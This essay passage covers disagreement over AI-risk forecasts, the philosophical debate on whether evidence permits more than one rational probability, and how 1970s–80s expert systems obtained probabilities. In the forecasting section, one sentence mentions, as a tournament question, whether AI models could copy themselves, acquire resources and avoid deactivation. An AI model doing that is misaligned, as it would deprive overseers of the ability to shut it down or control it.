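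Misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of the remaining gap. In a survey at the end, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The two groups also agreed on some important matters. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent probability to AI outperforming people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. The median probability of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years was 30 percent among sceptics and 40 percent among concerned participants. But the median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among concerned participants.

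The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair on opposite sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

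The answers to other questions could increase disagreement. One concerned participant thought there was a 33 percent chance that a robot would be able to assemble a complicated model car by 2030, and would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 17.5 to 21 percent if that happened. A sceptic thought the robot 75 percent likely but would stay at 1.1 percent either way. By the sceptic's forecast, the two would probably disagree more after seeing the same evidence.

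Each side would also learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030, and for the concerned it was whether AI safety researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic would not change their view at all if those researchers became less worried. The participants apparently did not treat all informed opinions as equally good evidence.

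Later results have not settled who was right. By mid-2025, 38 of the original tournament's shorter-term questions had been resolved, and the superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* looks ahead to the questions that will resolve in 2030, which may show whether people who predict events well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term risks. A separate panel answered new questions in April and May 2026. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 during the previous nine months. However, a large impact is not necessarily a catastrophe, and neither follow-up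 was a second round for the 22 participants.

Thoughtful people in the project exchanged arguments for weeks and still disagreed, and Aumann's theorem suggests several possible explanations. If they had shared a prior and their final probabilities had been common knowledge, they could not have remained 20 points apart. In the approximate version, a gap that large is possible only if *p* is no higher than 0.80. Perhaps they had different priors, or some of them updated badly. They may also have doubted that the others were reasoning well, and so had less reason to move towards the others' figures. The project did not measure anyone's prior, so its results cannot show which explanation is right, and the disagreement is not clear evidence for Savage.

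It could not fully test the participants' coherence either. For each question about the near future, participants stated how likely a yes was and how likely a catastrophe would be after a yes. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how likely a catastrophe would be after a no, instead of asking. The three figures were therefore always consistent with the participant's overall probability of catastrophe, even if the participant's own opinions were not.

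The participants still had different evidence at the end. A person can repeat an argument accurately without having the experience that makes it convincing to someone else, such as years of forecasting political events or working with AI models. Keynes could say that these differences justified different probabilities, or that one side had misjudged the evidence they shared. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether the disagreement persisted because of explicit reasoning, worldviews that are hard to put into words, or motives unrelated to the truth.

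Agreement would not have proved them rational either. Freeborn and colleagues analysed more than 3,000 discussions on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In their best model, concessions and empathy predicted success, while challenges to the other person's assumptions predicted failure. Appeals to logic and evidence also had a slightly negative effect. If people sometimes agree because someone was pleasant to them, their agreement does not show that the evidence required it.

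## Whether the same evidence can permit two rational beliefs

Lasting disagreement does not prove that someone is irrational. Ruth and Omar might both reason faultlessly from the same evidence about the coin and still reach different probabilities, 0.75 and 0.60. Since the 2000s, epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief) have argued about whether this is possible. Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to a proposition. Permissivists think that some evidence permits more than one. Richard Feldman gave uniqueness its name. Roger White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) gave permissivists theirs and contains the best-known arguments against them.

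### How much uniqueness requires

Titelbaum and Kopec, in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, separate three claims that people often treat as one: that evidence supports a proposition to only one degree, that it justifies only one attitude, and that everyone who has the evidence must take that attitude to be rational. A person can accept the first two and reject the last. If the ten tosses support heads to degree 0.70, it may be too strict to demand exactly that degree of belief, and someone at 0.71 may still be rational. Keynes could accept this, since he allowed for limited insight. Titelbaum and Kopec go much further, because they think that, outside deductive logic, evidence often supports a conclusion only relative to a method of reasoning, and that there are several rational methods.

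Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, shows that for Bayesians uniqueness combines two claims, that each person has only one permissible prior and that the same priors are permissible for everyone. Savage's view conflicts only with the first, because it allows Ruth and Omar the same wide choice of priors. Another permissivist might say that Ruth and Omar each have only one permissible prior, but that their priors differ. Either way, once Ruth has a prior, Bayes's rule leaves her no further choice, and her probability after the ten tosses has to be 0.75.

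Permissivists also differ over how far apart two rational people's beliefs can be when they have the same evidence. Some hold that one person can believe something while the other disbelieves it. Others allow only different degrees of confidence. Ruth and Omar disagree only mildly, since both think heads is more likely than tails.

Moderate views between Keynes's and Savage's require more than coherence but still permit more than one prior. Many of these views include the rule that if all you know about an event is that it has a 50 percent chance of happening, your probability for it should be 0.50. Meacham finds such a rule plausible enough to count strongly against the view that every coherent prior is permissible.

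| View | Priors it permits | What it implies about the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Keynes | None that departs from what the evidence supports, which may not be a number | Ruth and Omar cannot both be right |
| Carnap's axioms | Any with a positive λ | Both are permitted, but not the watcher who is certain of ten heads in twenty tosses |
| Coherence and the rule about chance | Any that match known chances | Both are permitted, unless they know that the coin is fair |
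| Savage, on the usual reading | Any that are coherent | Ruth, Omar and the watcher are all permitted |

### A pill that picks a belief

White's simplest argument is that the evidence in a trial cannot support both the defendant's guilt and his innocence. Permissivists agree that it cannot do so for one person. Meacham gives the example of a machine with a red light. Seeing the light should make you more confident that the machine works if you think it comes on when the machine is working, and less confident if you think it signals a fault. Meacham concludes that evidence supports a claim only relative to background beliefs and, ultimately, to a prior. White could reply that there is only one rational prior, but that would assume what he set out to prove. Demircioğlu (2022) similarly complains that defenders of uniqueness need to show that only evidence determines what is rational, but typically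 argue for something else.

In *Extreme Permissivism Revisited*, Tokhadze (2022) offers an improved version of White's argument, directed against the view that the same evidence can permit both belief and disbelief. Even if it succeeds, it does not rule out milder disagreements like Ruth and Omar's.

White's more famous argument is about the point of weighing evidence. Suppose the evidence permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She could study the evidence, or she could take a pill that gives her one of these beliefs at random. Either way, she will end up with a permitted belief, so White thinks the pill gives her just as good a chance of being right. Since that is absurd, he concludes that the evidence cannot permit both beliefs.

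Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, replies that the juror has standards for weighing evidence and thinks they tend to lead her to the truth. For a Bayesian, these standards are her prior. A random pill might give her a belief that conflicts with her standards, so she expects to be more accurate without it. She would have no more reason to take a pill that also changed her standards, because she trusts the ones she has now.

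Schoenfield's reply works for probabilities too. Suppose a pill will set Ruth's probability to either 0.75 or 0.60, with equal chances, and she wants the lowest squared penalty on the next toss. By her current probabilities, she expects a penalty of 0.1875 at 0.75 and 0.21 at 0.60. The pill would raise her expected penalty to about 0.199, so she should refuse it. Omar expects 0.24 at 0.60 and 0.2625 at 0.75, so he should refuse it too.

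But the watcher can say the same, since she gives heads 0.2 and by her own probabilities any other figure would do worse. Simpson, in *Permissivism and the arbitrariness objection*, argues that Schoenfield has not removed the arbitrariness, although a different appeal to standards might. Schoenfield admits that people have no reason to trust their standards apart from the standards themselves, but points out that defenders of uniqueness have no independent reason to think theirs are the uniquely rational ones. She is right that both sides share this problem, but that does not help Ruth answer Omar or the watcher.

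### Ten people in a room

Titelbaum and Kopec question White's assumption that if two beliefs are permissible, a rational person has only an even chance of reaching the true one. Two beliefs can both be permissible without being equally likely to be reached, just as a jar can contain both red and green jellybeans without containing equal numbers of each.

Titelbaum and Kopec imagine ten people who have the same evidence but reason about it differently. Each time they consider a hypothesis, nine agree and one disagrees, and the nine are always right. Nobody can predict who will disagree, but in the long run each person does so a tenth of the time, and is therefore right 90 percent of the time. Someone who took a pill that caused a random belief would be right only half the time. Titelbaum and Kopec think that all ten may rationally follow their own reasoning, including whoever is wrong on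 a given hypothesis.

A defender of uniqueness can insist that at most one of the ten methods is rational. Titelbaum and Kopec discuss a more interesting reply, that the ten people do not have quite the same evidence because each also knows what their own reasoning suggested. This reply saves uniqueness but makes it much less useful, since it no longer settles what people should conclude from the evidence they share. The example also depends on everyone in the room knowing that each method is right nine times in ten, and Ruth and Omar have no such record for their priors. It therefore shows that methods can be reliable even though they sometimes disagree, but not that Ruth's and Omar's methods are reliable.

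It also helps to explain how permissivists should treat disagreement. Suppose that Ruth is in the room, that everyone's reasoning recommends either 0.90 or 0.10, and that hers recommends 0.90. She asks someone at random and finds that he is at 0.10. If the hypothesis is true, only one of the nine others disagrees with her, and if it is false, all nine do. By Bayes's rule, her new probability is

(0.9 × 1/9) / (0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.5.

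She knew all along that somebody in the room disagreed with her, and this gave her no reason to change her mind. Meeting such a person at random does give her a reason, because it makes it more likely that she is the odd one out. The philosopher Thomas Kelly had argued that if both opinions are reasonable, and both people know it, neither has a reason to change their opinion when they meet. The example shows that this is not always true. But when Ruth meets Omar, she already knows what he saw and how he started, so she learns nothing more about the coin from his 0.60.

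### Changing sides without new evidence

White also argued that if two beliefs are permissible, it should be fine to switch between them at will. Meacham replied that no Bayesian can accept this, because changing a probability without new evidence violates conditionalization. Ruth could have started with the same probabilities as Omar, but she cannot change hers to 0.60 now without new evidence.

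A related argument concerns a juror who is confident enough of the defendant's guilt to convict him, although the evidence would also have permitted a lower confidence that called for an acquittal. White thinks permissivists must let her acquit a man she is sure is a murderer. Meacham answers that people should act on the probabilities they have, not on others they might have had. These are good replies for anyone who thinks a person must stick to her prior. Levi did not think so, and a permissivist who agrees with him needs another account of when Ruth may switch between beliefs that the evidence permits.

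Meacham also considers the complaint that permissivism lets a perfectly rational person end up far from the truth. Uniqueness allows this too, because evidence can be misleading, and someone with the one rational prior may then reach the wrong conclusion. We could rate each view by the worst beliefs it permits, which would favour uniqueness, or by the best, which would favour permissivism. Meacham sees no reason to prefer one test to the other.

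Kelly thinks that White has at most shown that one person cannot have two rational options, so two people could still rationally differ. *In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism* challenges this reply by arguing that there are ways to turn a case where two people may differ into one where a single person may rationally hold either belief. If so, permissivists have to answer White's arguments directly.

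### Trusting other people's reasoning

Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016), in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*, assume that people do some good by criticising one another's beliefs as irrational and praising them as rational, and ask what that good is. It cannot just be an increase in reliability, because we also criticise beliefs that are reliable. A well-known example is an imaginary clairvoyant whose hunches are nearly always true but who has no reason to trust them.

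Dogramaci and Horowitz argue that calling beliefs rational or irrational encourages everyone to reason by the same reliable rules. If a colleague looks into Bob's office and reports that he is there, you can believe her without looking yourself or checking how often she has been right before, because you would have believed the same thing on her evidence. People can then divide the work of collecting evidence and drawing conclusions from it. If permissivism were true, a rational colleague might reason by different rules from yours, and her word would be less safe to rely on. Dogramaci and Horowitz intend this argument to count against even mild permissivism about probabilities.

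But Ruth can sometimes use Omar's opinion without sharing his prior. Suppose Omar watches ten tosses alone and tells her only that his probability is now 0.60. If she knows his prior, she can work out that he saw eight heads and move to 0.75 herself. Dogramaci and Horowitz could reply that a common set of rules would save her this extra work, and that she would rarely know a stranger's prior.

This is a fair answer, but any common prior would save the same work. If everybody began with twenty imaginary tosses, they could rely on one another as easily as if everybody began with two. So the argument gives people a reason to settle on one standard, much as drivers have a reason to keep to the same side of the road, but it doesn't show that the evidence favours a particular standard. Dogramaci and Horowitz deny that the choice is arbitrary, since people regard their own standards as the most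 reliable available. They also suggest that a good way to judge what is rational on some evidence is to ask what you would believe if you had it. Ruth will recommend 0.75 by that method, and Omar 0.60.

In a talk titled *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, Schoenfield suggested that on some views the dispute comes dangerously close to being merely verbal. In the coin example, Ruth could call Omar rational if the word means "made no mistake in reasoning" and decline to if it means "reasons in a way I would rely on without checking", without changing her mind about anything.

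### Beliefs at the edge of the range

Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, raises a problem about how people's beliefs fit with their opinions about which beliefs are rational. Suppose the evidence permits any probability for heads from 0.60 to 0.75, and Ruth is at 0.75. She can hardly be sure exactly where the range ends, and for all she knows, the highest permissible figure is 0.74. But she may be certain that 0.68, near the middle, is permissible. It then seems irrational for her to stay at 0.75, which might be irrational, when she could move to 0.68, which she knows is rational. If so, 0.75 was not permissible, and the same reasoning applies to whatever figure is now at the edge.

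This argument is about degrees of confidence, so giving up the claim that evidence permits both belief and disbelief does not avoid it. It has less force if what is rational for Ruth depends on her prior. She cannot then move to 0.68 to be safe, because that figure is rational only for people who started with different priors. But if only some priors are permissible, the same problem arises in choosing a prior. Ruth may doubt whether starting with two imaginary tosses is permissible, while feeling sure that starting with eight is.

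Savage escapes the problem because he allows any coherent prior, so he sets no boundary between two and eight. The argument therefore works best against moderate permissivists, who want to allow Omar's belief but rule out absurd ones. Defenders of uniqueness may not know which probability is rational either, but they don't know of any other probability that would also be permissible.

### Dinosaurs, elephants and ravens

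Schoenfield's positive case for permissivism begins with an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Palaeontologists who have read the same books and papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems wrong to call most of them irrational. One response is that people almost never have exactly the same evidence, since each has a lifetime of different experience. Schoenfield replies that if we count such differences as relevant evidence, we can no longer say who is better informed. A philosopher who knows the layout of more grocery stores than a palaeontologist does would then have evidence about dinosaurs that the palaeontologist lacks.

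We learn nothing about dinosaurs from grocery stores, but we might learn something from years of handling fossils, or of watching promising theories fail, even if nobody could put it in a paper. The dinosaur case therefore doesn't settle whether two rational people could disagree on exactly the same evidence. Ross (2021) is also unimpressed by such cases. Of five counterexamples to uniqueness that Kopec and Titelbaum had collected, Ross thinks only one causes any difficulty, and that a slight change to the thesis would deal with it.

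Schoenfield's argument from precision is better. If uniqueness applies to exact probabilities, there is one correct number for your confidence that more than three hundred elephants exist. There would also be a minimum number of black ravens, perhaps 28, that anyone must see before they may believe that all ravens are black. It is hard to see how being rational would enable people to recognise such a number.

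Dogramaci and Horowitz reply that permissivists are no better off, because they need to know where a permissible range begins and ends. They add that the uniquely rational attitude could be an interval instead of a number, which is close to how Keynes viewed many probabilities. These replies address how we could know the correct number, but Schoenfield also asks what would make it correct. General principles, such as matching known chances or preferring the best explanation, do not determine it, so she thinks defenders of uniqueness must accept a great many facts about rationality that have no explanation.

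### Gaining truth and avoiding error

Kelly suggested another source of rational disagreement in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2014). The philosopher William James had said that we aim both to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. We could achieve the first aim by believing everything or the second by believing nothing. Kelly thought there may be several reasonable ways to balance the two aims between these extremes.

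The same evidence can plausibly permit two rational responses when belief is yes-or-no. Suppose two people both give a coin a 0.75 probability of landing heads. One thinks a false belief is twice as bad as a true belief is good, so she should believe anything with a probability above 2/3. The other thinks it is four times as bad, so she should believe only what has a probability above 4/5. The first therefore believes the coin will land heads, while the second suspends judgment.

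Kelly once doubted that different aims could justify different probabilities on the same evidence, but he later thought the idea worked as well for probabilities as for outright beliefs. In his kind of example, two people have the same evidence about an election. One cares more about gaining truth and gives the Democrat a probability of 0.70, while the other cares more about avoiding error and gives 0.60. Horowitz argues in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"* that differing aims cannot justify these figures.

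Comparing two penalties for inaccuracy shows why. The squared penalty is never more than 1, but a logarithmic penalty grows without limit as someone becomes more confident of something false, so it suits people who dread serious error. Yet under either penalty, someone whose degree of belief is 0.70 expects to do best by staying at 0.70. Horowitz points out that this is true of all penalties of the kind most theorists accept, and that conditionalization gives the lowest expected penalty under all of them. If two people have the same evidence and both conditionalize, a difference between 0.70 and 0.60 must come from their priors.

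Some penalties lack this property, but they lead to strange behaviour. If the penalty is simply the gap between a person's probability and the result, someone at 0.70 expects to do best by jumping to 1 without any new evidence. Horowitz also considers an example from Sarah Moss in which an evil scientist is about to change your probability from 0.70 to either 0.60 or 0.80, and lets you choose. Your aims might matter here, because the squared penalty treats the two changes as equally bad, while the logarithmic penalty makes 0.80 slightly worse. But ordinary disagreements about elections do not involve this kind of choice. Kelly's suggestion therefore supports permissivism about yes-or-no beliefs but does not help Ruth and Omar.

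### Green emeralds

Most of these arguments about probability are ultimately about the prior, and an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows how much depends on it. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue, so the evidence is exactly what we would expect whether all emeralds were green or all were grue. Bayes's rule therefore multiplies the probabilities of both hypotheses by the same factor. If Ruth began by thinking "all green" a hundred times as probable as "all grue", she will still think so after seeing a million emeralds. Someone who began with the opposite opinion will keep it too, at least until the date arrives.

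Nearly everyone thinks that "all green" is the more reasonable hypothesis. A defender of uniqueness has to explain why a prior that favours it is correct, and how strongly the correct prior favours it. The principle of indifference was meant to answer such questions, and White defended a version of it. Meacham objects that the principle does not help until we know when a person has no more reason to believe one thing than another, which was also the problem with the factory's cubes.

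Titelbaum argues that any single relation of support must favour words like "green" over words like "grue". People cannot learn from experience which words to favour, he thinks, because they would already need to know this to tell what their experience supports. So either they know it independently of experience, or they cannot tell what their evidence supports. Keynes would have said that they know it by direct insight, while Timothy Williamson accepts that people sometimes cannot tell. Titelbaum finds both options too extreme and prefers to give up uniqueness.

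A permissivist has to explain what is wrong with the person who expects blue emeralds. If coherence is the only requirement, nothing is wrong with her. Meacham notes that a permissivist can say that people like us should expect green ones, because human beings probably have similar priors. This may explain why we agree with one another, but not why she is mistaken. The rule about known chances excludes neither her nor the watcher who gives heads 0.2, who may believe that the stranger has rigged the tosses to produce ten heads in twenty.

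Forrester (2023), in *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, presses this point against permissivists in general. He argues that they have collected examples in which the evidence seems to permit several attitudes, but cannot explain why it does so in those cases or how many attitudes it permits. Savage has an explanation, but it also counts the watcher as rational. A moderate permissivist needs a principle that excludes her but allows both Ruth's two imaginary tosses and Omar's twenty. Carnap's axioms do this, but they ultimately rest on intuition, as Keynes's logical relation did.

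## Expert systems and the question of whose probabilities they hold

Ruth and Omar can leave their disagreement about the coin unresolved, but anyone who writes a program that reasons with probabilities has to give it particular numbers. In the 1970s and 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers built expert systems, which gave advice in a narrow field by applying knowledge collected from specialists. A medical system needed figures for how strongly a symptom indicates a disease, and a mineral exploration system for how strongly a type of rock indicates ore. Usually nobody had counted enough cases to supply these figures. Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976), in *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*, wrote that without adequate samples, designers had to rely on the subjective judgement of experts.

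### Numbers that do not fit together

Their method became part of PROSPECTOR, a program for mineral exploration. To take invented figures, suppose a geologist gives a site a prior probability of 0.10 of containing ore, and thinks that finding altered rock there would multiply the odds on ore by 20, while finding none would halve them. The odds start at 1 to 9. With altered rock they become 20 to 9, a probability of 0.69, and without it they become 1 to 18, a probability of 0.05.

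The method also needs a prior for the altered rock, because users are often unsure whether they have found any. Suppose the geologist puts this at 0.30. A coherent prior for ore would then be 0.30 × 0.69 + 0.70 × 0.05, which is 0.24, not 0.10. Duda and colleagues expected to find inconsistencies in most collections of experts' statements, and these can cause serious errors. A user who reports being 30 percent sure of altered rock adds nothing to what the geologist already thought, yet the probability of ore would rise from 0.10 to 0.24.

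One remedy is to force the calculation to pass through the geologist's prior for ore. The probability of ore then rises in a straight line from 0.05 to 0.10 as the user's confidence in altered rock goes from 0 to 0.30, and in a steeper line from 0.10 to 0.69 as that confidence goes from 0.30 to 1. A user who is 65 percent sure gets 0.39, where the ordinary calculation would give 0.47. The jump disappears, but the geologist's numbers are still incoherent. Savage had admitted that the requirement of coherence only reveals such a conflict, which can be removed in infinitely many ways. Programmers who keep the prior for ore and adjust the rest to fit are choosing one of those ways for the geologist, so the final probability is partly theirs.

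Other researchers gave up on standard probability. In a passage that Cheeseman later quoted, the designers of MYCIN, a program for diagnosing and treating blood infections and meningitis, described an expert who agreed that three observations made it 0.7 probable that a bacterium was streptococcus. But he was uneasy about accepting a 0.3 probability that it was not streptococcus, because he did not regard the observations as evidence against streptococcus at all. The designers decided to measure support for and against a conclusion separately, and they gave each rule a certainty factor between −1 and 1. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes this factor as the change in the expert's belief. Certainty factors became the most popular way of handling uncertainty in systems built from if-then rules.

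### Cheeseman's case for probability alone

Cheeseman argued in 1985 that certainty factors and the other new schemes were unnecessary, because probability was enough. He thought people had turned away from it because they took probabilities to be frequencies, which are useless for a patient whose combination of symptoms nobody has seen before. He defined the probability of a proposition, given particular evidence, as a number between 0 and 1 that measures "an entity's belief" in it. The word "entity" allows a machine to have probabilities too. On this definition a proposition has no single probability, though ideal believers with the same information should agree on one. Most of this agrees with Keynes, and Kyburg classed Cheeseman with him.

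Cheeseman replied that the MYCIN puzzle comes from leaving out the prior. Suppose the three observations raised the probability of streptococcus from 0.01 to 0.7. The probability that the bacterium is something else then fell from 0.99 to 0.3. The observations therefore strongly support streptococcus, whichever of the two probabilities the expert considers.

Cheeseman also cited the physicist Richard Cox's proof that anyone who measures plausibility by a single number and accepts a few conditions, such as giving equivalent problems the same answer, must follow the ordinary rules of probability. Like Savage's theorem, Cox's result limits how probabilities can be combined but doesn't supply the initial ones, and Cheeseman agreed that these priors had historically been the main source of difficulty.

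Cheeseman relied on Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy to fill in missing probabilities. Suppose 60 percent of patients with a disease have a fever and 50 percent have a rash, and nobody knows whether the two are connected. Maximum entropy treats them as independent among those patients, so 30 percent should have both. If doctors later find both in 45 percent, they have discovered a connection. Cheeseman called the assumption a neutral background against which such patterns show up. He thought that when a prediction failed, one should add the new information and keep the principle.

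This is a good reason to use maximum entropy as a working assumption, but not a good reason to think that the evidence supports 30 percent. Cheeseman himself wrote that the principle makes "stronger predictions than the current information warrants", because it treats that information as complete. Two ideal believers who adopt the principle will agree, but their agreement comes partly from the principle and not only from what they know about the patients.

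He did not regard experts' numbers as authoritative. People estimate probabilities badly, he wrote, and anyone who has watched an expert give one figure and later a completely different one must wonder about a system built on such figures. He would rather have derived these systems directly from data. This attitude suits the weak sense of "subjective", in which an expert tries to estimate a value fixed by the evidence and may get it wrong. If experts were only reporting their own confidence, a different figure might mean only that they had changed their minds.

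### A ship in the Atlantic

Cheeseman knew that people objected to equal priors because the answer depends on what one treats as equal. He accepted Jaynes's solution to Bertrand's problem about chords and added an example of his own. If we know only that a ship is somewhere in the Atlantic, he thought, we should give equal areas equal probability. Because the ocean is roughly diamond-shaped, the ship is then more likely to be at a latitude near the equator than at one near the poles.

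Then someone orders the ship to a particular latitude, but interference scrambles the message so badly that we can't tell which. He argued that once the ship has had time to get there, we should give every latitude equal probability.

Suppose a simplified ocean is divided into five bands of latitude of equal height, with areas in the ratio 1:3:5:3:1. Before the order, the middle band has a 5/13 (0.38) probability of containing the ship, and the northernmost has 1/13 (0.08). Afterwards, each band has 0.20. A square mile in the northernmost band was as likely to contain the ship as one in the middle band before the order, and is five times as likely after it.

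Cheeseman concluded that we cannot spread probability evenly over whatever we like, because an even spread over areas is uneven over latitudes, and vice versa. We have to look at what we know about how the ship came to be where it is. The example of the scrambled order is persuasive because the order was about latitude. Someone might still object that owners seldom send ships into polar ice, and so give the far north a probability below 0.20. Cheeseman granted that background knowledge usually leads to unequal priors, though we may be uncertain of their values, and that in complex cases "there is no substitute for a careful analysis of each problem".

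That is sensible advice, but it weakens his claim about ideal believers. Two careful analysts may give the polar ice different weight, and he gave no procedure for deciding whose analysis is correct. His position depends on there being a correct analysis, as Keynes's depended on there being a relation for people to perceive.

### Fred and the slippery streets

The statistician Glenn Shafer disputed the assumption that a reasoner must have all the numbers that Bayes's rule requires. In *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, which dates from 1985, Shafer (2013) gives the example of Fred, who speaks truthfully 80 percent of the time and otherwise says whatever comes into his head. Fred announces that the streets are slippery. If he is being truthful, they are, but if he is being careless, they may or may not be. Shafer therefore assigns a degree of belief of 0.80 to "slippery" and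 0 to "not slippery", and leaves the other 0.20 uncommitted.

A Bayesian needs two more numbers: *p*, the prior probability that the streets are slippery, and *q*, the probability that a careless remark of Fred's will happen to be true. The probability that they are slippery, given what he said, is then

(0.8p + 0.2pq) / (0.8p + 0.2pq + 0.2(1 − p)(1 − q)).

This is 0.90 if *p* and *q* are both 0.5, but 0.50 if *p* is only 0.1. Shafer agreed that the Bayesian calculation is better when there is evidence about the values of *p* and *q*. But he thought one might have no idea how often Fred's careless remarks are true, and that this need not be ignorance of some definite chance, because Fred's carelessness may not resemble a game of chance.

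Suppose there is also a thermometer, 99 percent likely to be working, that reads 31 degrees Fahrenheit, and traffic prevents ice from forming at that temperature. Fred and the thermometer cannot both be right, so Shafer discards that combination and rescales the others:

| | Before comparing them | After | Streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred truthful, thermometer working | 0.792 | 0 | impossible |
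| Fred truthful, thermometer broken | 0.008 | 0.04 | slippery |
| Fred careless, thermometer working | 0.198 | 0.95 | not slippery |
| Fred careless, thermometer broken | 0.002 | 0.01 | either |

The degree of belief in "slippery" falls to 0.04, and the degree of belief in "not slippery" is 0.95. Designers of expert systems liked this way of combining evidence because they could add or remove independent items one at a time, much as they did with if-then rules. A Bayesian design, by contrast, requires a fixed set of judgements.

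*Belief in Belief Functions* (2013), a Bayesian reply, treats such models as unfinished probability models. It gives two examples that lead to identical degrees of belief in Shafer's sense but different Bayesian probabilities. Fred's announcement, for instance, yields a degree of belief of 0.80 whether the streets are slippery every other day or one day in ten. Anyone who knows how often they are slippery should use that knowledge. If nobody knows, a Bayesian has to invent a prior probability that they are slippery. Shafer's refusal to do so is close to Keynes's view that some evidence does not determine a numerical probability.

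In 1988 the journal *Computational Intelligence* published a debate about a new paper by Cheeseman. One reply was titled *Against the Unjustified Use of Probabilities* (Greiner, 1988). In a later reply to Cheeseman, which the blogger gusl quotes, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern called probability the best method available but denied that it was the best for every application. Most of his objections to the Bayesian position concerned how to assign probabilities and compute with them. Ronald Loui, who programmed Kyburg's rules for choosing among known frequencies, wrote more bluntly in *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013), also from the 1980s, that AI had "left the age when inventing such numbers was condoned".

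The alternatives had the same problem. In Clark, Baldwin and colleagues' *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*, John Lemmer pointed out that probabilities are hard to get from experts, and that degrees of belief like Shafer's should be harder still, because there are more of them and their meaning is less intuitive. Paul Cohen doubted that the choice of numbers mattered much, and wanted researchers to study what a system should do when it is uncertain. Many contributors thought that different problems call for different methods. Systems that do use probability still need a source for their numbers.

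### Probabilities of probabilities

Adding a second layer of probabilities was one way to ease the bad conscience that Kyburg had noticed. An expert might give 0.8 as the probability that someone in a blue suit will choose a blue tie, but be no more than 50 percent confident in that figure. Savage felt surer of some probabilities than of others, but he used that feeling only to guide which ones to revise when they conflicted.

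Kyburg proved that the second layer makes no difference to a decision. Suppose a die is loaded in one of two ways. The probability that it lands on two is 0.6 under the first loading and 0.1 under the second. Ruth gives the first loading a probability of 0.3 and the second 0.7. Someone offers her a bet that wins $4 if the next roll is a two and loses $1 otherwise.

She can work out the bet's value under each loading and then average. Under the first it is 0.6 × $4 − 0.4 × $1, or $2.00, and under the second it is 0.1 × $4 − 0.9 × $1, or −$0.50. The average is 0.3 × $2.00 − 0.7 × $0.50, which is $0.25. Or she can combine the two layers first:

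| | Two | Not a two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First loading | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Second loading | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Her probability for a two is 0.25, and the bet is worth 0.25 × $4 − 0.75 × $1, again $0.25. The general proof only changes the order of the sums. If Q_i is her probability that loading *i* is the true one, P_i(w) is the probability of outcome *w* under that loading, and U(w) is what the bet pays, then

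Σ_i Q_i × (Σ_w P_i(w) × U(w)) = Σ_w (Σ_i Q_i × P_i(w)) × U(w).

The bracketed expression on the right is her ordinary probability for *w*. If she bet on the next roll using any other probability, her bet would contradict her own beliefs, and a cunning bettor could exploit her.

The layers do matter if Ruth can get more evidence before betting. Suppose Omar is certain that a two has probability 0.25 on every roll, so he values the bet at $0.25, as Ruth does. Omar would learn nothing from seeing a trial roll. If Ruth saw a two, her probability for another would rise to 0.46 and the bet would be worth $1.30 to her. If she saw anything else, her probability would fall to 0.18 and she would refuse the bet. With the trial roll, the bet is worth 0.25 × $1.30, or about $0.33, to her, so she should pay up to about seven cents to see it. Cheeseman made a similar point about a box that prints digits.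 The probability that the next digit is a 7 may be 0.10 both before any digits appear and after 10,000 of them, but at first we expect more evidence to change it. Keynes had called this difference weight.

The table already contains what Ruth needs to value the trial roll, so Kyburg could still say that one set of probabilities, over loadings and rolls together, is enough. His result doesn't apply to people who, like Levi, hold a set of probability functions and refuse to put weights on them. It does mean that people uneasy about relying on personal opinion can't avoid it by weighting the loadings. The 0.3 and 0.7 are Ruth's opinions just as much as the 0.25, and someone who gave the loadings different weights would reach a different figure.

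### An expert's probabilities in Pathfinder

Pathfinder was probably the most thorough attempt to build a system from one person's probabilities. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began it in 1983 to help pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases. Heckerman and colleagues report that it covered more than 60 diseases and more than 130 features. A pathologist entered what she saw under the microscope, and the program listed the possible diseases with their probabilities and suggested what to look for next.

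The latest version of Pathfinder contained many thousands of probabilities, some as small as one in a million, and measuring them all as frequencies would have taken too long and cost too much. The team therefore took them from Bharat Nathwani, a specialist in lymph-node disease. In their notation, every probability depends on the knowledge of the person who provides it. They had first looked for alternatives to probability, but returned to it because of theoretical work and experiments. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, Heckerman (2013) used Pathfinder to compare Bayes's rule with two other methods, one related to Shafer's theory.

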